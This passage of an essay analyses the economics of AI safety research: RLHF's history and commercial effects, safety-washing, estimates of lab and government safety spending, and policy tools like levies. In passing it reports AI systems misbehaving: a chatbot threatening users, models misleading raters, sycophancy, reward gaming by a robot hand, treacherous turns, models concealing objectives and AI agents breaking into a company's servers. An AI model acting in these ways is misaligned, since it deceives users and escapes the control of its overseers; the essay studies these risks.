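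Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, provided the missing evidence. Microsoft released it in February 2023, apparently after supervised training without RLHF, and it soon began insulting and threatening users. Habryka called it economically unviable. Other commenters suspected that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. On this evidence, RLHF improved answers somewhat and may have had a larger effect on whether a company was willing to release a chatbot.

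### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He thought John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or an equally good method. Another commenter noted that several groups had worked on training models without reinforcement learning to follow instructions at about the same time as InstructGPT.

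Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab Habryka knew of with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He wanted examples of labs without such ties using the technique. Cohere and others hired for RLHF after ChatGPT's success had made the rewards clear, so their hiring doesn't settle whether they would have tried the technique otherwise.

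Christiano argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF could matter even if others would have built it anyway, because most research has an effect by making something happen sooner or in a better way. But he conceded that the head start on RLHF was less valuable than he had hoped. He had expected methods like debate to start working on fairly small language models, and underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have worked on something else until larger models were available.

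He thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models in the first place. Amodei's teams at OpenAI scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly to have models worth giving feedback to. In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan and others also published "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power. Amodei has since agreed with a colleague's recollection that the safety team did this work partly because good forecasts would make people take safety seriously. Competitors could also use the forecasts to decide what to build next.

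### What companies paid for, and what they left

Once RLHF improved a product, companies paid for it without grants or legal pressure. Arrow's problem didn't stop them, because each company gained by applying the method to its own models even though competitors could copy what OpenAI had published. RLHF spread to careful and careless labs alike. By contrast, if a safety method only adds cost, careful labs are likely to adopt it while the rest ignore it and get further ahead.

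A donor should therefore be wary of paying for work that is about to become profitable. Suppose a $10 million grant produces a method that labs would otherwise have developed two years later. The grant makes the method available two years sooner, but much of the later benefit goes to the labs, which save money on their own research. If the same grant solves a problem that no lab has reason to work on, the donor can take credit for the whole effect. In 2017, though, few people expected RLHF to become profitable. Outside money can be most useful at that stage, when an idea still looks impractical, but nobody can be sure then which ideas will become profitable.

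RLHF trains a model to win the approval of its raters, and a lab's revenue depends on the approval of its customers. Raters and customers tend to miss the same faults, so neither the training nor the market does much to reduce wrong answers that look right.

Casper and colleagues separate problems that better versions of RLHF could solve, such as tired or careless raters, from fundamental ones that would require a different approach. One fundamental problem is that people can't judge difficult work well. In an experiment they cite, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model, even with unlimited time. In another, people overlooked security holes that an AI coding assistant had introduced.

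Raters can also be misled, and RLHF then rewards the outputs that misled them. Models trained this way can sound confident when they are wrong. They can also be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this RLHF causes. In one robotics example, people watching flat images trained a mechanical hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of toward the object, and the raters couldn't tell the difference.

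RLHF also failed to stop jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It offers little protection against what Christiano and others call a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it can do serious damage, because raters would approve of everything the model did before the turn.

Companies neglect some of these problems more than others. Customers who pay for an AI agent to write software will eventually notice if the software doesn't work, so a lab can earn money by finding better ways to check difficult code. But customers won't discover a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it can succeed in acting against people, by using the product. Work on that problem falls mostly to people with other motives, including lab employees, academics and donors who fear a catastrophe.

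Which safety research is profitable can change, however. Labs have had a stronger commercial reason to work on containing AI agents since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. They had much less to gain from this work while an escape was hypothetical.

### When safety research makes AI more useful

The dispute over RLHF is about a capabilities externality, which occurs when safety research also makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. Even a small speed-up can matter if research is steadily making AI safer. Suppose that researchers reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point each year until human-level AI arrives. A project that makes it arrive four weeks sooner, the top of Christiano's range for ChatGPT, would lose 0.08 points of that reduction. At the earlier rate of $34 trillion a point, the loss is worth about $2.6 trillion to Americans.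 With Habryka's figure of 16 weeks, it is 0.31 points, or about $10 trillion. The project makes the world safer only if it directly reduces risk by more than the amount lost.

The example treats all weeks of research as equally valuable, but Christiano expects most good safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. An early speed-up would shorten the time they spend with weak systems but might not shorten that later period, which would make the loss smaller. However, the number of safety researchers has grown over the years, so fewer will be ready for the later period if it arrives sooner.

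The same line of research can start mainly as safety work and end mainly as capabilities work. One commenter, who thought RLHF had done little to cause the AI race, said a new paper making it twice as data-efficient would be basically a capabilities paper. By then the first papers had shown that the method worked, and further improvements mostly helped companies make better products. Christiano himself wrote that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research and that each project needs its own argument.

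Publishing a list of what AI still can't do carries a similar risk, since developers may use it to decide what to work on. Alignment researchers usually reply that developers already know most of the obstacles but don't know how to overcome them. That is probably true of most such lists, but the scaling laws came closer to giving developers the solution.

### When safety research makes developers bolder

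People often respond to protection by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had offset the benefits of new car-safety rules by driving more dangerously. Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. In Gan's model, three racing labs speed up when safety research improves and so lose about a quarter of the benefit.

Safety research could also make things worse overall if it removes only the faults developers can see. For example, a lab might release a model only if at most 1 in 1,000 of its test answers looks harmful.

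| | Harmful-looking answers before RLHF | After RLHF | Chance of a hidden, catastrophic fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Stronger model | 10 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

Without RLHF, the lab can release only the weaker model. RLHF lets the stronger model pass the test too, so the lab releases it. Users see no more bad answers than they would have seen from the weaker model without RLHF, but the risk of catastrophe is ten times as high. The lab has applied its own standard correctly, but that standard doesn't measure catastrophic risk.

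There is little direct evidence that RLHF led companies to release chatbots sooner. Habryka believed that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was their tendency to make controversial statements, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over this. If so, RLHF probably brought forward some releases, but nobody has measured how many or by how much.

Developers can also become bolder because they expect to solve safety problems later. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. But other labs were following OpenAI's progress, and GPT-3 prompted some of them to put more resources into their own large models.

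Some people in AI safety also worry that if researchers prevent small accidents, politicians may not act before a large one. The Hugging Face incident raised more concern than many papers had. But small accidents do harm, and a containment method that prevents one might also prevent a disaster. Donors who leave cheap safeguards unfunded in the hope of a useful scare would need to be very confident that the scare would stay small and that politicians would respond well. Bolder behavior isn't inevitable either, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes it easier for competing firms to hold back.

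### Safetywashing

Safety-washing is easy when the same research makes AI both safer and more capable. In an early warning summarized by van der Merwe and Stafforini, Lizka Vaintrob compared safety-washing to greenwashing and thought it could mislead investors, employees and regulators as well as customers. She suggested countering it with common safety standards and trustworthy audits.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues checked how closely the results of dozens of language models on safety benchmarks followed the models' general capability. They measured capability by combining each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score. Many safety benchmarks followed that score closely, including a popular test of truthfulness, so a lab could report progress on them just by training a larger model. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons,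 by contrast, more capable models tended to look more dangerous.

A high correlation between a safety property and capability suggests that companies will improve that property anyway as they pursue capability, so a donor's money would probably add more where the correlation is weak or negative. The property still matters, because a truthful model is better than an untruthful one, whatever made it truthful. Ren and colleagues compared existing models and didn't test what happens when a lab spends more on a particular kind of safety research, so their results can't show what any one project contributed.

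The correlations also describe models from 2024 and earlier, which did far less on their own than today's agents. A model could score higher on a test of truthfulness while also getting better at concealing its objectives. Anthropic has warned investors that its own models have become better at such concealment.

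## How much do frontier labs spend on catastrophic-risk research?

Nobody outside the labs knows exactly. Publicly available figures suggest that Anthropic spends between about $270 million and $2.9 billion a year. The range is wide mostly because people disagree about which work counts. For the other labs, outsiders rely mainly on headcounts, job postings and lists of publications.

Suppose a lab employs 20 people who study how models might deceive their developers, 30 who study models' inner workings, 100 who build filters against misuse, 50 who work on policy and 200 who reduce factual errors. All 400 could say they work on safety, but a count of catastrophic-risk researchers might include only the first group, the first two or the first three, giving a total of 20, 50 or 150. Job titles aren't enough to decide whom to count, because someone who builds filters may work on bioweapons or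 on spam.

Labs can also decide for themselves what to label as safety work. According to Tech Brew, Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a description that could cover all 400 people.

### How many people work on safety?

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compared safety staff with total headcount at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed.

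Olson calls this a rough estimate. Mentat points out that she doesn't disclose her method or define a safety role, which could mean alignment research, testing, content moderation or policy. The labs also vary widely around the average, from two or three people at xAI to roughly 200 at OpenAI. If those two figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 people between them.

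*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a survey of the whole field, gives much lower numbers for the labs. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Only 90 of the technical staff were at large AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The survey also lists 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, and it omits xAI.

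The survey's headcounts are what its author calls intuitive guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. This method works better for a small nonprofit, where nearly everyone belongs in the count, than for a company with thousands of employees. For the labs, the survey mostly inferred headcounts from research agendas and included only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. As a result, it lists 29 people at Goodfire, a young company that specializes in interpretability, and 30 at Google DeepMind. The author concedes that many other lab employees may work on safety part of the time.

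Readers of the survey thought its numbers were low. One estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the survey's estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 version, and inferred that the current ones might also be 50% to 100% too low. The author replied that part of the rise came from a change of method, because the new version counts each organization's current staff for every year since its founding.

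The counts differ most for OpenAI, which has 15 technical safety researchers in the survey and about 200 safety staff in the count that Mentat reports. Hiring between 2025 and March 2026 may explain some of the gap, but a thirteenfold difference must come mostly from how each count defines safety staff. OpenAI's critics and defenders can therefore each cite the figure that supports their view.

The survey may be a better guide to the field's growth than to its size. It finds that the number of technical safety researchers grew by about 21% a year. A commenter who compared this with data on capabilities researchers thought their number was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If both rates held for five years, the number of safety researchers would grow to 2.6 times its starting level, but the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would fall by between 30% and 52%.

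Job postings show where the labs want to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, analyzed roles open in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%, after growing quickly over the previous year. OpenAI's 21 chip-development openings were 3% of its total, which implies around 700 openings, including about 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales and related roles.

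Denain and Hutcheson don't count safety roles separately. Some of the 50 research openings at OpenAI were presumably for safety, but a lab may also list safety jobs under engineering or policy. They warn that a posting describes a job the company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that one listing can lead to ten hires or none. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could be used to track safety openings over time with a fixed definition of a safety role.

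### What share of their publications is about safety?

Publications are easier to count than people. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from the titles how likely each publication was to be about safety, then fitted a trend for each company.

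The safety share had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI, and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. He also offered a less damning explanation, that Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more.

Finke's method counts a blog post about a small experiment the same as a paper that took a large team a year. It also compares Google DeepMind's list of papers with selected posts on the other companies' websites. After he shared the analysis on a forum, a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which he had missed. This makes the decline at Anthropic doubtful, and he agreed that he should produce a second version.

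Another commenter objected that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, so public output understates their capabilities work. A better list wouldn't fix this. Suppose a lab completes 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects, and publishes 60 of the first and 90 of the second. Safety is 10% of its research but 40% of its publications. If the lab becomes more secretive and publishes only 30 capabilities papers, the safety share rises to 67% without any additional safety research. Google DeepMind's share is also hard to compare because it publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its Gemini models.

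Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample for the Social Science Research Council. They gathered papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 383 of the companies' papers as research on safety and reliability, and they list 2,157 other papers. Safety and reliability therefore made up about 15% of the companies' output, compared with 12% at the universities. (The table labels the larger number as all generative AI papers, but the study's overall total adds up only if it leaves the safety papers out.)

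The 15% figure is far too broad to measure catastrophic-risk research. It includes work on bias and ordinary reliability, much of which companies would do for their customers anyway. The companies' work in this category increasingly focused on alignment and testing models before release, which are closer to catastrophic risk.

Strauss and colleagues regard this concentration as a problem, arguing that commercial pressure and concern about existential risk have drawn attention away from harms already happening. They found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, or commercial liabilities like copyright and coding errors. Critics who want more catastrophic-risk research and critics who want more research on present harms can therefore both cite these figures, but moving money from one kind of research to the other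 would satisfy only one group.

### What happened to OpenAI's pledge of 20%?

A lab can also say how much computing power it gives to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said OpenAI never came close to providing it. The team received a much smaller allocation in the regular quarterly budget, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

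Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his own departure. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker report, the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

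The six sources were anonymous, and some said they feared losing their jobs or shares. They disagreed over whether the shortage had existed from the start or became worse after Sutskever helped to remove Altman briefly in November 2023, but all agreed that the team got far less than a fifth.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power has been tripling each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026. One of Kahn's sources also said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. A pledge that outsiders can check would have to specify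 the total, the period and the work that counts.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published figures on its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that because AI runs on computing power, how developers allocate it shows where they are concentrating their efforts. Anthropic says computing power is also among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify.

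Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of July 13 to 20, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Among R&D tasks that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12%. Both figures exclude the computing power that serves customers, which is much of Anthropic's total.

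Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative because it excludes research that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the computing power for classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for misuse. The company also says that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't represent its whole effort. For example, an interpretability team may spend months studying a model that took thousands of chips to train, but need only a few chips for the work.

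These are fair qualifications, but one week is a short sample. A large training run that week would have lowered the safety share, and a pause between runs would have raised it. Anthropic also decided for itself which projects counted as safety research. It describes the measurements as prototypes and plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations check them. Until other labs use the same definitions, readers can't tell from the 6% whether Anthropic does more than its competitors.

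Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more thorough system. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including its chip-hours, user, model and data, and would publish totals by type of work. Dean and Larsen designed this mainly to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they care most about separating capabilities research from everything else. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a slowdown, but if 6% means six percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reports.

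### A dollar estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, more than drug companies such as Merck and Eli Lilly spent on their ongoing research. That total doesn't separate safety from other research, and American accounting rules don't require a company to split its R&D spending by purpose. A safety budget is also absent from the ten main takeaways that Mowshowitz drew from the registration statement the company filed before selling shares. An outsider therefore has to build an estimate from other figures:

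1. **Total R&D.** At the rate of the first half of the year, Anthropic spends about $19.5 billion a year.
2. **Safety staff.** The field survey's 40 researchers were about 1.7% of the company when it had approximately 2,300 employees, a figure that Fortune gave in late 2025. Anthropic now has more than 5,000, so the same share would be 87 people. At the 3.4% that Olson found across four labs, it would be 170.
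3. **Cost per person.** Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is at least $1.2 million a year.
4. **Computing power.** Suppose that 80% of R&D spending goes on computing power. This is an assumption, not a reported figure. The total is then $15.6 billion, and safety's 6% comes to about $940 million. Divided among 170 people, that is $5.5 million each. The two narrower estimates below use the same amount per person.
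5. **The broadest definition.** No count of staff or computing power covers everything that someone might call safety. The 15% of company papers that Strauss and colleagues classified as safety and reliability offers a crude substitute, applied here to the whole R&D budget.

| What counts | People | Staff cost | Computing power | Total a year | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated technical teams, at their 2025 size | 40 | $50 million | $220 million | $270 million | 1.4% |
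| The same teams, if they grew with the company | 87 | $100 million | $480 million | $580 million | 3.0% |
| Safety staff at the four-lab average | 170 | $200 million | $940 million | $1.1 billion | 5.8% |
| All safety and reliability research | – | – | – | $2.9 billion | 15% |

The total rises elevenfold from the narrowest definition to the broadest, and other assumptions change it less. If computing power accounts for only half of R&D spending, the third estimate falls from $1.1 billion to about $790 million. If safety researchers cost twice as much as the average employee, which is plausible given how hard labs compete for them, the same estimate rises to $1.3 billion.

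The first-half figures may also be out of date. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That includes the cost of serving customers, but if half of it goes to R&D and safety still receives 6% of that half, the safety researchers' computing power alone costs $1.2 billion a year.

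Anthropic probably spends less on catastrophic-risk research than the third estimate, because its 6% may include safety research on everyday harms. Even the 40 people in the narrowest estimate include interpretability researchers, whose findings can also help fix ordinary faults. But the 6% leaves out dual-purpose research, some of which may reduce catastrophic risk. A reasonable guess for Anthropic seems to be hundreds of millions of dollars a year, possibly more than $1 billion. Multiplying this guess by the number of labs wouldn't give a reliable total, because xAI, with two or three safety staff, can't be spending a similar amount.

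### Why a small share doesn't prove that labs spend too little

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion of a $10 billion R&D budget on safety, and the next year spends $2 billion of a $40 billion budget. Its safety spending has doubled, but the share of its budget spent on safety has fallen from 10% to 5%. A critic could cite the lower share and the lab could cite the higher spending, but neither figure would show whether $2 billion was enough.

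Comparisons with other projects don't help much either. In the discussion of the field survey, one reader compared how few people work on AI safety with how many work on climate change. The survey's author replied with figures from ChatGPT: about 400,000 people for the Apollo program, around 3,000 for the human genome project, and only Newton for the law of gravitation. The author concluded that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. This may be true of AI safety, but a list of successful projects can't show how many people it needs.

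Whether a lab spends too little depends on how much the next dollar of research would reduce the risk. Headcounts and percentages don't measure this effect, and Jones's estimates of optimal spending depend on the same unknown number.

That number depends on what researchers would do with the money. A lab might have several promising experiments it lacks the chips to run, or it might have only weak ideas left to fund. The extra research might duplicate work at another lab, or produce a method that no lab adopts because it slows their models down. One commenter on Finke's analysis said that nothing the labs' safety teams do could prevent extinction. If that were right, spending even half a lab's budget on the same kind of research would not reduce the risk.

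A large share can hide a shortfall too, especially if safety-washing has inflated it. But the share is somewhat informative when a lab measures it the same way every year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger begins when AI gets ahead of safety research, so the relative pace of the two matters as well as the amount of safety work. A steady fall in the safety share while models became more dangerous would be a reason to look more closely. It wouldn't prove a shortfall, because a cheap discovery can be worth more than a large budget.

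Projects that a lab turns down are better evidence, because they show what the next dollar could have bought. OpenAI refused its Superalignment researchers the chips for specific experiments they wanted to run. Those refusals suggest that the team could have used more resources, at least in 2023 and 2024. They don't prove that the experiments were worth the cost, since every research team wants more computing power and some of the proposals may have been poor. Outside evaluators could judge this better with access to a lab's internal requests, where they could see which safety projects the lab rejected, what each would have cost and whether the researchers had good reason to expect results.

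## What do governments pay, and what could they require?

Governments are the usual providers of public goods because they can tax. When Ana, Ben and Chloe tried to buy three lamps for their lane, their agreement collapsed and they ended up with one. If the town council had charged each of them $300 and bought three lamps, each would have received $670 worth of light. All three would have been better off than with the single lamp, and none of them could have backed out.

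Taxation doesn't guarantee the right amount, though, because the council still has to guess what light is worth to the residents, and voters rarely reward a politician for preventing a disaster. A government may therefore provide too little of a public good even when only its own citizens benefit.

### Why states free-ride on one another

Countries face the same problem as the three neighbours when a good protects everyone on Earth, because there is no world government to tax them. Suppose a $1 billion research program would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 in a million. At $10 million a life, the program would be worth $3.4 billion to the United States, which would gain even if it paid for it alone. The program would be worth only $690 million to Britain, which has about 69 million people, so Britain would rather get the benefit for free by waiting for the United States to pay.

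In 1966 Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used this reasoning to explain why larger members of NATO tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence than smaller ones. On their theory, we should expect large countries to pay for most AI safety research but still spend too little on it, because they have no financial reason to count the benefit to other countries.

Countries also differ in what they can do with the results of safety research. Blomquist and colleagues observe that cooperation on safety has been left to a few decision-makers because some nations develop frontier AI and others mostly use it. Canada or Singapore can pay for a better test of dangerous capabilities, but neither has much power to make a lab in California run it.

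### What governments spend

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes since 2023. Their budgets cover different periods and activities, so the amounts below can't simply be added up.

| Country | Program | Amount | Period | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2025 Spending Review | Testing, in-house research, staff and some grants |
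| UK | Addition to the institute's budget | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| UK | Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, partly private | Launched 2025 | Research grants |
| UK | AI Security Institute Challenge Fund | £5 million | Launched 2025 | Research grants |
| UK | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Announced 2024 | Research |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $11 million | Fiscal 2026 | Testing, standards and some research |
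| EU | AI Office contracts for outside experts | About €9 million | Tendered 2025 | Testing and risk assessment |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Research and administration |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Research on trustworthy technology, including AI safety |

Japan's AI Safety Institute belongs to a larger agency that promotes information technology, and its Chinese counterpart is a network of existing institutions. Neither has a budget that is easy to compare with those of other countries' institutes.

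The £240 million comes from the settlement described in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Over four years, it would be £60 million a year, or about $80 million. This fits *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, which puts the American center's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The extra £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

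Most of the British money doesn't go to outside researchers. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, advises policymakers and does its own research. Its main grant program, the Alignment Project, gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, up to £1 million each. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, according to the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and others also contributed, so the public share was at most about £21 million. The Challenge Fund offers another £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The public grants from both programs equal roughly a tenth of the institute's £240 million.

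A different agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds and runs Safeguarded AI, the largest research program in the table. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the Alignment Project's initial budget was small compared with Safeguarded AI's £59 million.

In the United States, the center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more money, states that NIST received $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the center. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the center's budget as $11 million and reports that the administration has requested $28 million for fiscal 2027. Some of the new money would promote the industry, since the listed aims of the increase include faster AI innovation and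 the global adoption of American AI, along with testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

Congress may provide more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding. A separate discussion draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). An authorization only permits the spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes next year's science budgets as unsettled, with temporary funding due to run out on December 11.

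In January the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money. A lab saves money if taxpayers pay for tests it would otherwise run itself, although government testers may also find faults that the lab would prefer to keep quiet.

Money for using AI has been much easier to find. In July the U.S. government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in federally backed science, even though overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is more than 450 times the center's annual budget, though it may cover several years.

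The American center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is also producing less public knowledge. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Secrecy can be justified for dangerous findings, as at a lab, but it also keeps useful testing methods from university researchers and other countries.

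The British, American and Canadian AI safety institutes together cost about $100 million a year. Even the narrowest estimate of Anthropic's safety spending is $270 million. Governments therefore seem to add a modest amount to what labs already spend, at least through these institutes.

Olson's theory doesn't explain these budgets well. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, yet its institute has about eight times the budget of the American one. The United States may do more of this work elsewhere, for instance in its intelligence agencies. Britain may also expect rewards that other countries don't share, such as early access to new models, influence over technical standards and a larger pool of AI researchers in London.

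The rest of Britain's October package fits the theory better. It includes £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These total £295 million, about two and a half times the addition to the AI Security Institute. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens has more reason to pay for patching a British hospital's software, which mainly helps people in Britain, than for a better alignment method, which helps everyone.

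### Grants and tax credits

A government can pay for safety research directly, subsidize labs that do it, or require labs to pay for it. Anthropic is a convenient example for comparing these policies. It spends about $19.5 billion a year on R&D, of which $1.1 billion goes to safety, according to the earlier estimate based on average staffing.

Grants suit the research that Arrow thought companies would neglect most, because the government can pay for a result that no company could sell and require the researchers to publish it. But a grant doesn't make any lab use the result, and it may replace private money. If a lab would have spent $80 million of its own on a project and the government gives it $100 million to spend instead, the public has bought only $20 million of additional research.

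Relabelling is harder with grants than with the other policies, because experts review each proposal. Applicants can still describe the work they already do in the funder's preferred terms. A lab that wants its agents to finish more tasks could present that project as research on keeping them under control. Reviewers would then have to work out how much of the project a profit-seeking company would pay for without the grant.

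There is good evidence from other fields that public grants can lead to useful discoveries. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that each extra $10 million from the US National Institutes of Health led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Patents are a much poorer measure of catastrophic-risk research, whose most valuable results may never earn anyone money.

A tax credit lowers the cost of research and lets each lab choose its own projects. This uses the lab's expertise, but it does little about the gap between private and social value. The $1 trillion lab in the earlier example, whose research had diminishing returns, stopped after spending $4 billion because the fifth billion was worth only $625 million to its owners. A 40% credit would reduce the cost of that fifth billion to $600 million, so the lab would spend it. But the government would pay 40% of all $5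 billion, so taxpayers would spend $2 billion to get $1 billion of extra research.

In the example, this is still an excellent deal, because the fifth billion is worth $2.1 trillion to Americans. But Americans would want the lab to spend $16 billion, and the sixteenth billion is worth only $305,000 to the owners, so the credit would have to cover more than 99.9% of the cost. At that rate, the government might as well give a grant and choose the project.

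The American research credit doesn't favor safety over capabilities, since companies can claim it for both. A special credit for safety would, but it would also give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a similar incentive in China, where companies qualified for a lower tax rate if they spent enough on R&D. They estimated in 2021 that about 24% of the reported R&D was relabeled spending on other things. Safety research would probably be easier to fake than R&D, because even honest experts disagree about what counts as safety.

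Tax credits can also increase genuine research. In 2023 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that a more generous British credit substantially increased both R&D and patenting. But the companies they studied were tiny compared with frontier labs, and small companies are more likely to lack the cash for research they want to do.

### A levy or a required share

A levy would require labs to pay a percentage of their capability research spending into a common fund for safety research. If Anthropic spends 94% of its R&D budget on capabilities, a 5% levy would raise about $920 million a year from that company alone, more than 11 times the British institute's annual budget. Every lab would have to contribute, so none could free-ride on the others, and an independent fund could choose projects for their value to the public.

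A levy also makes capability research more expensive, and so charges labs for some of the risk they impose on outsiders. The government could charge them for all of it only if it knew how much harm each dollar of capability research is likely to cause, and nobody knows that. A 5% levy would probably not slow a race much if labs expect the winner to earn trillions.

The obvious way for a lab to avoid the levy is to relabel capability research as safety research. At 5%, it would save $50 million for each $1 billion it relabelled. Labs could also describe research as customer service or move it to another country. If the government taxed all R&D, including safety research, labs would gain nothing by calling capability research safety research, but Anthropic would pay about $55 million on its safety research. A charge on all the computing power a lab uses would have the same advantage, and auditors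 can count chips more easily than they can judge a researcher's purpose.

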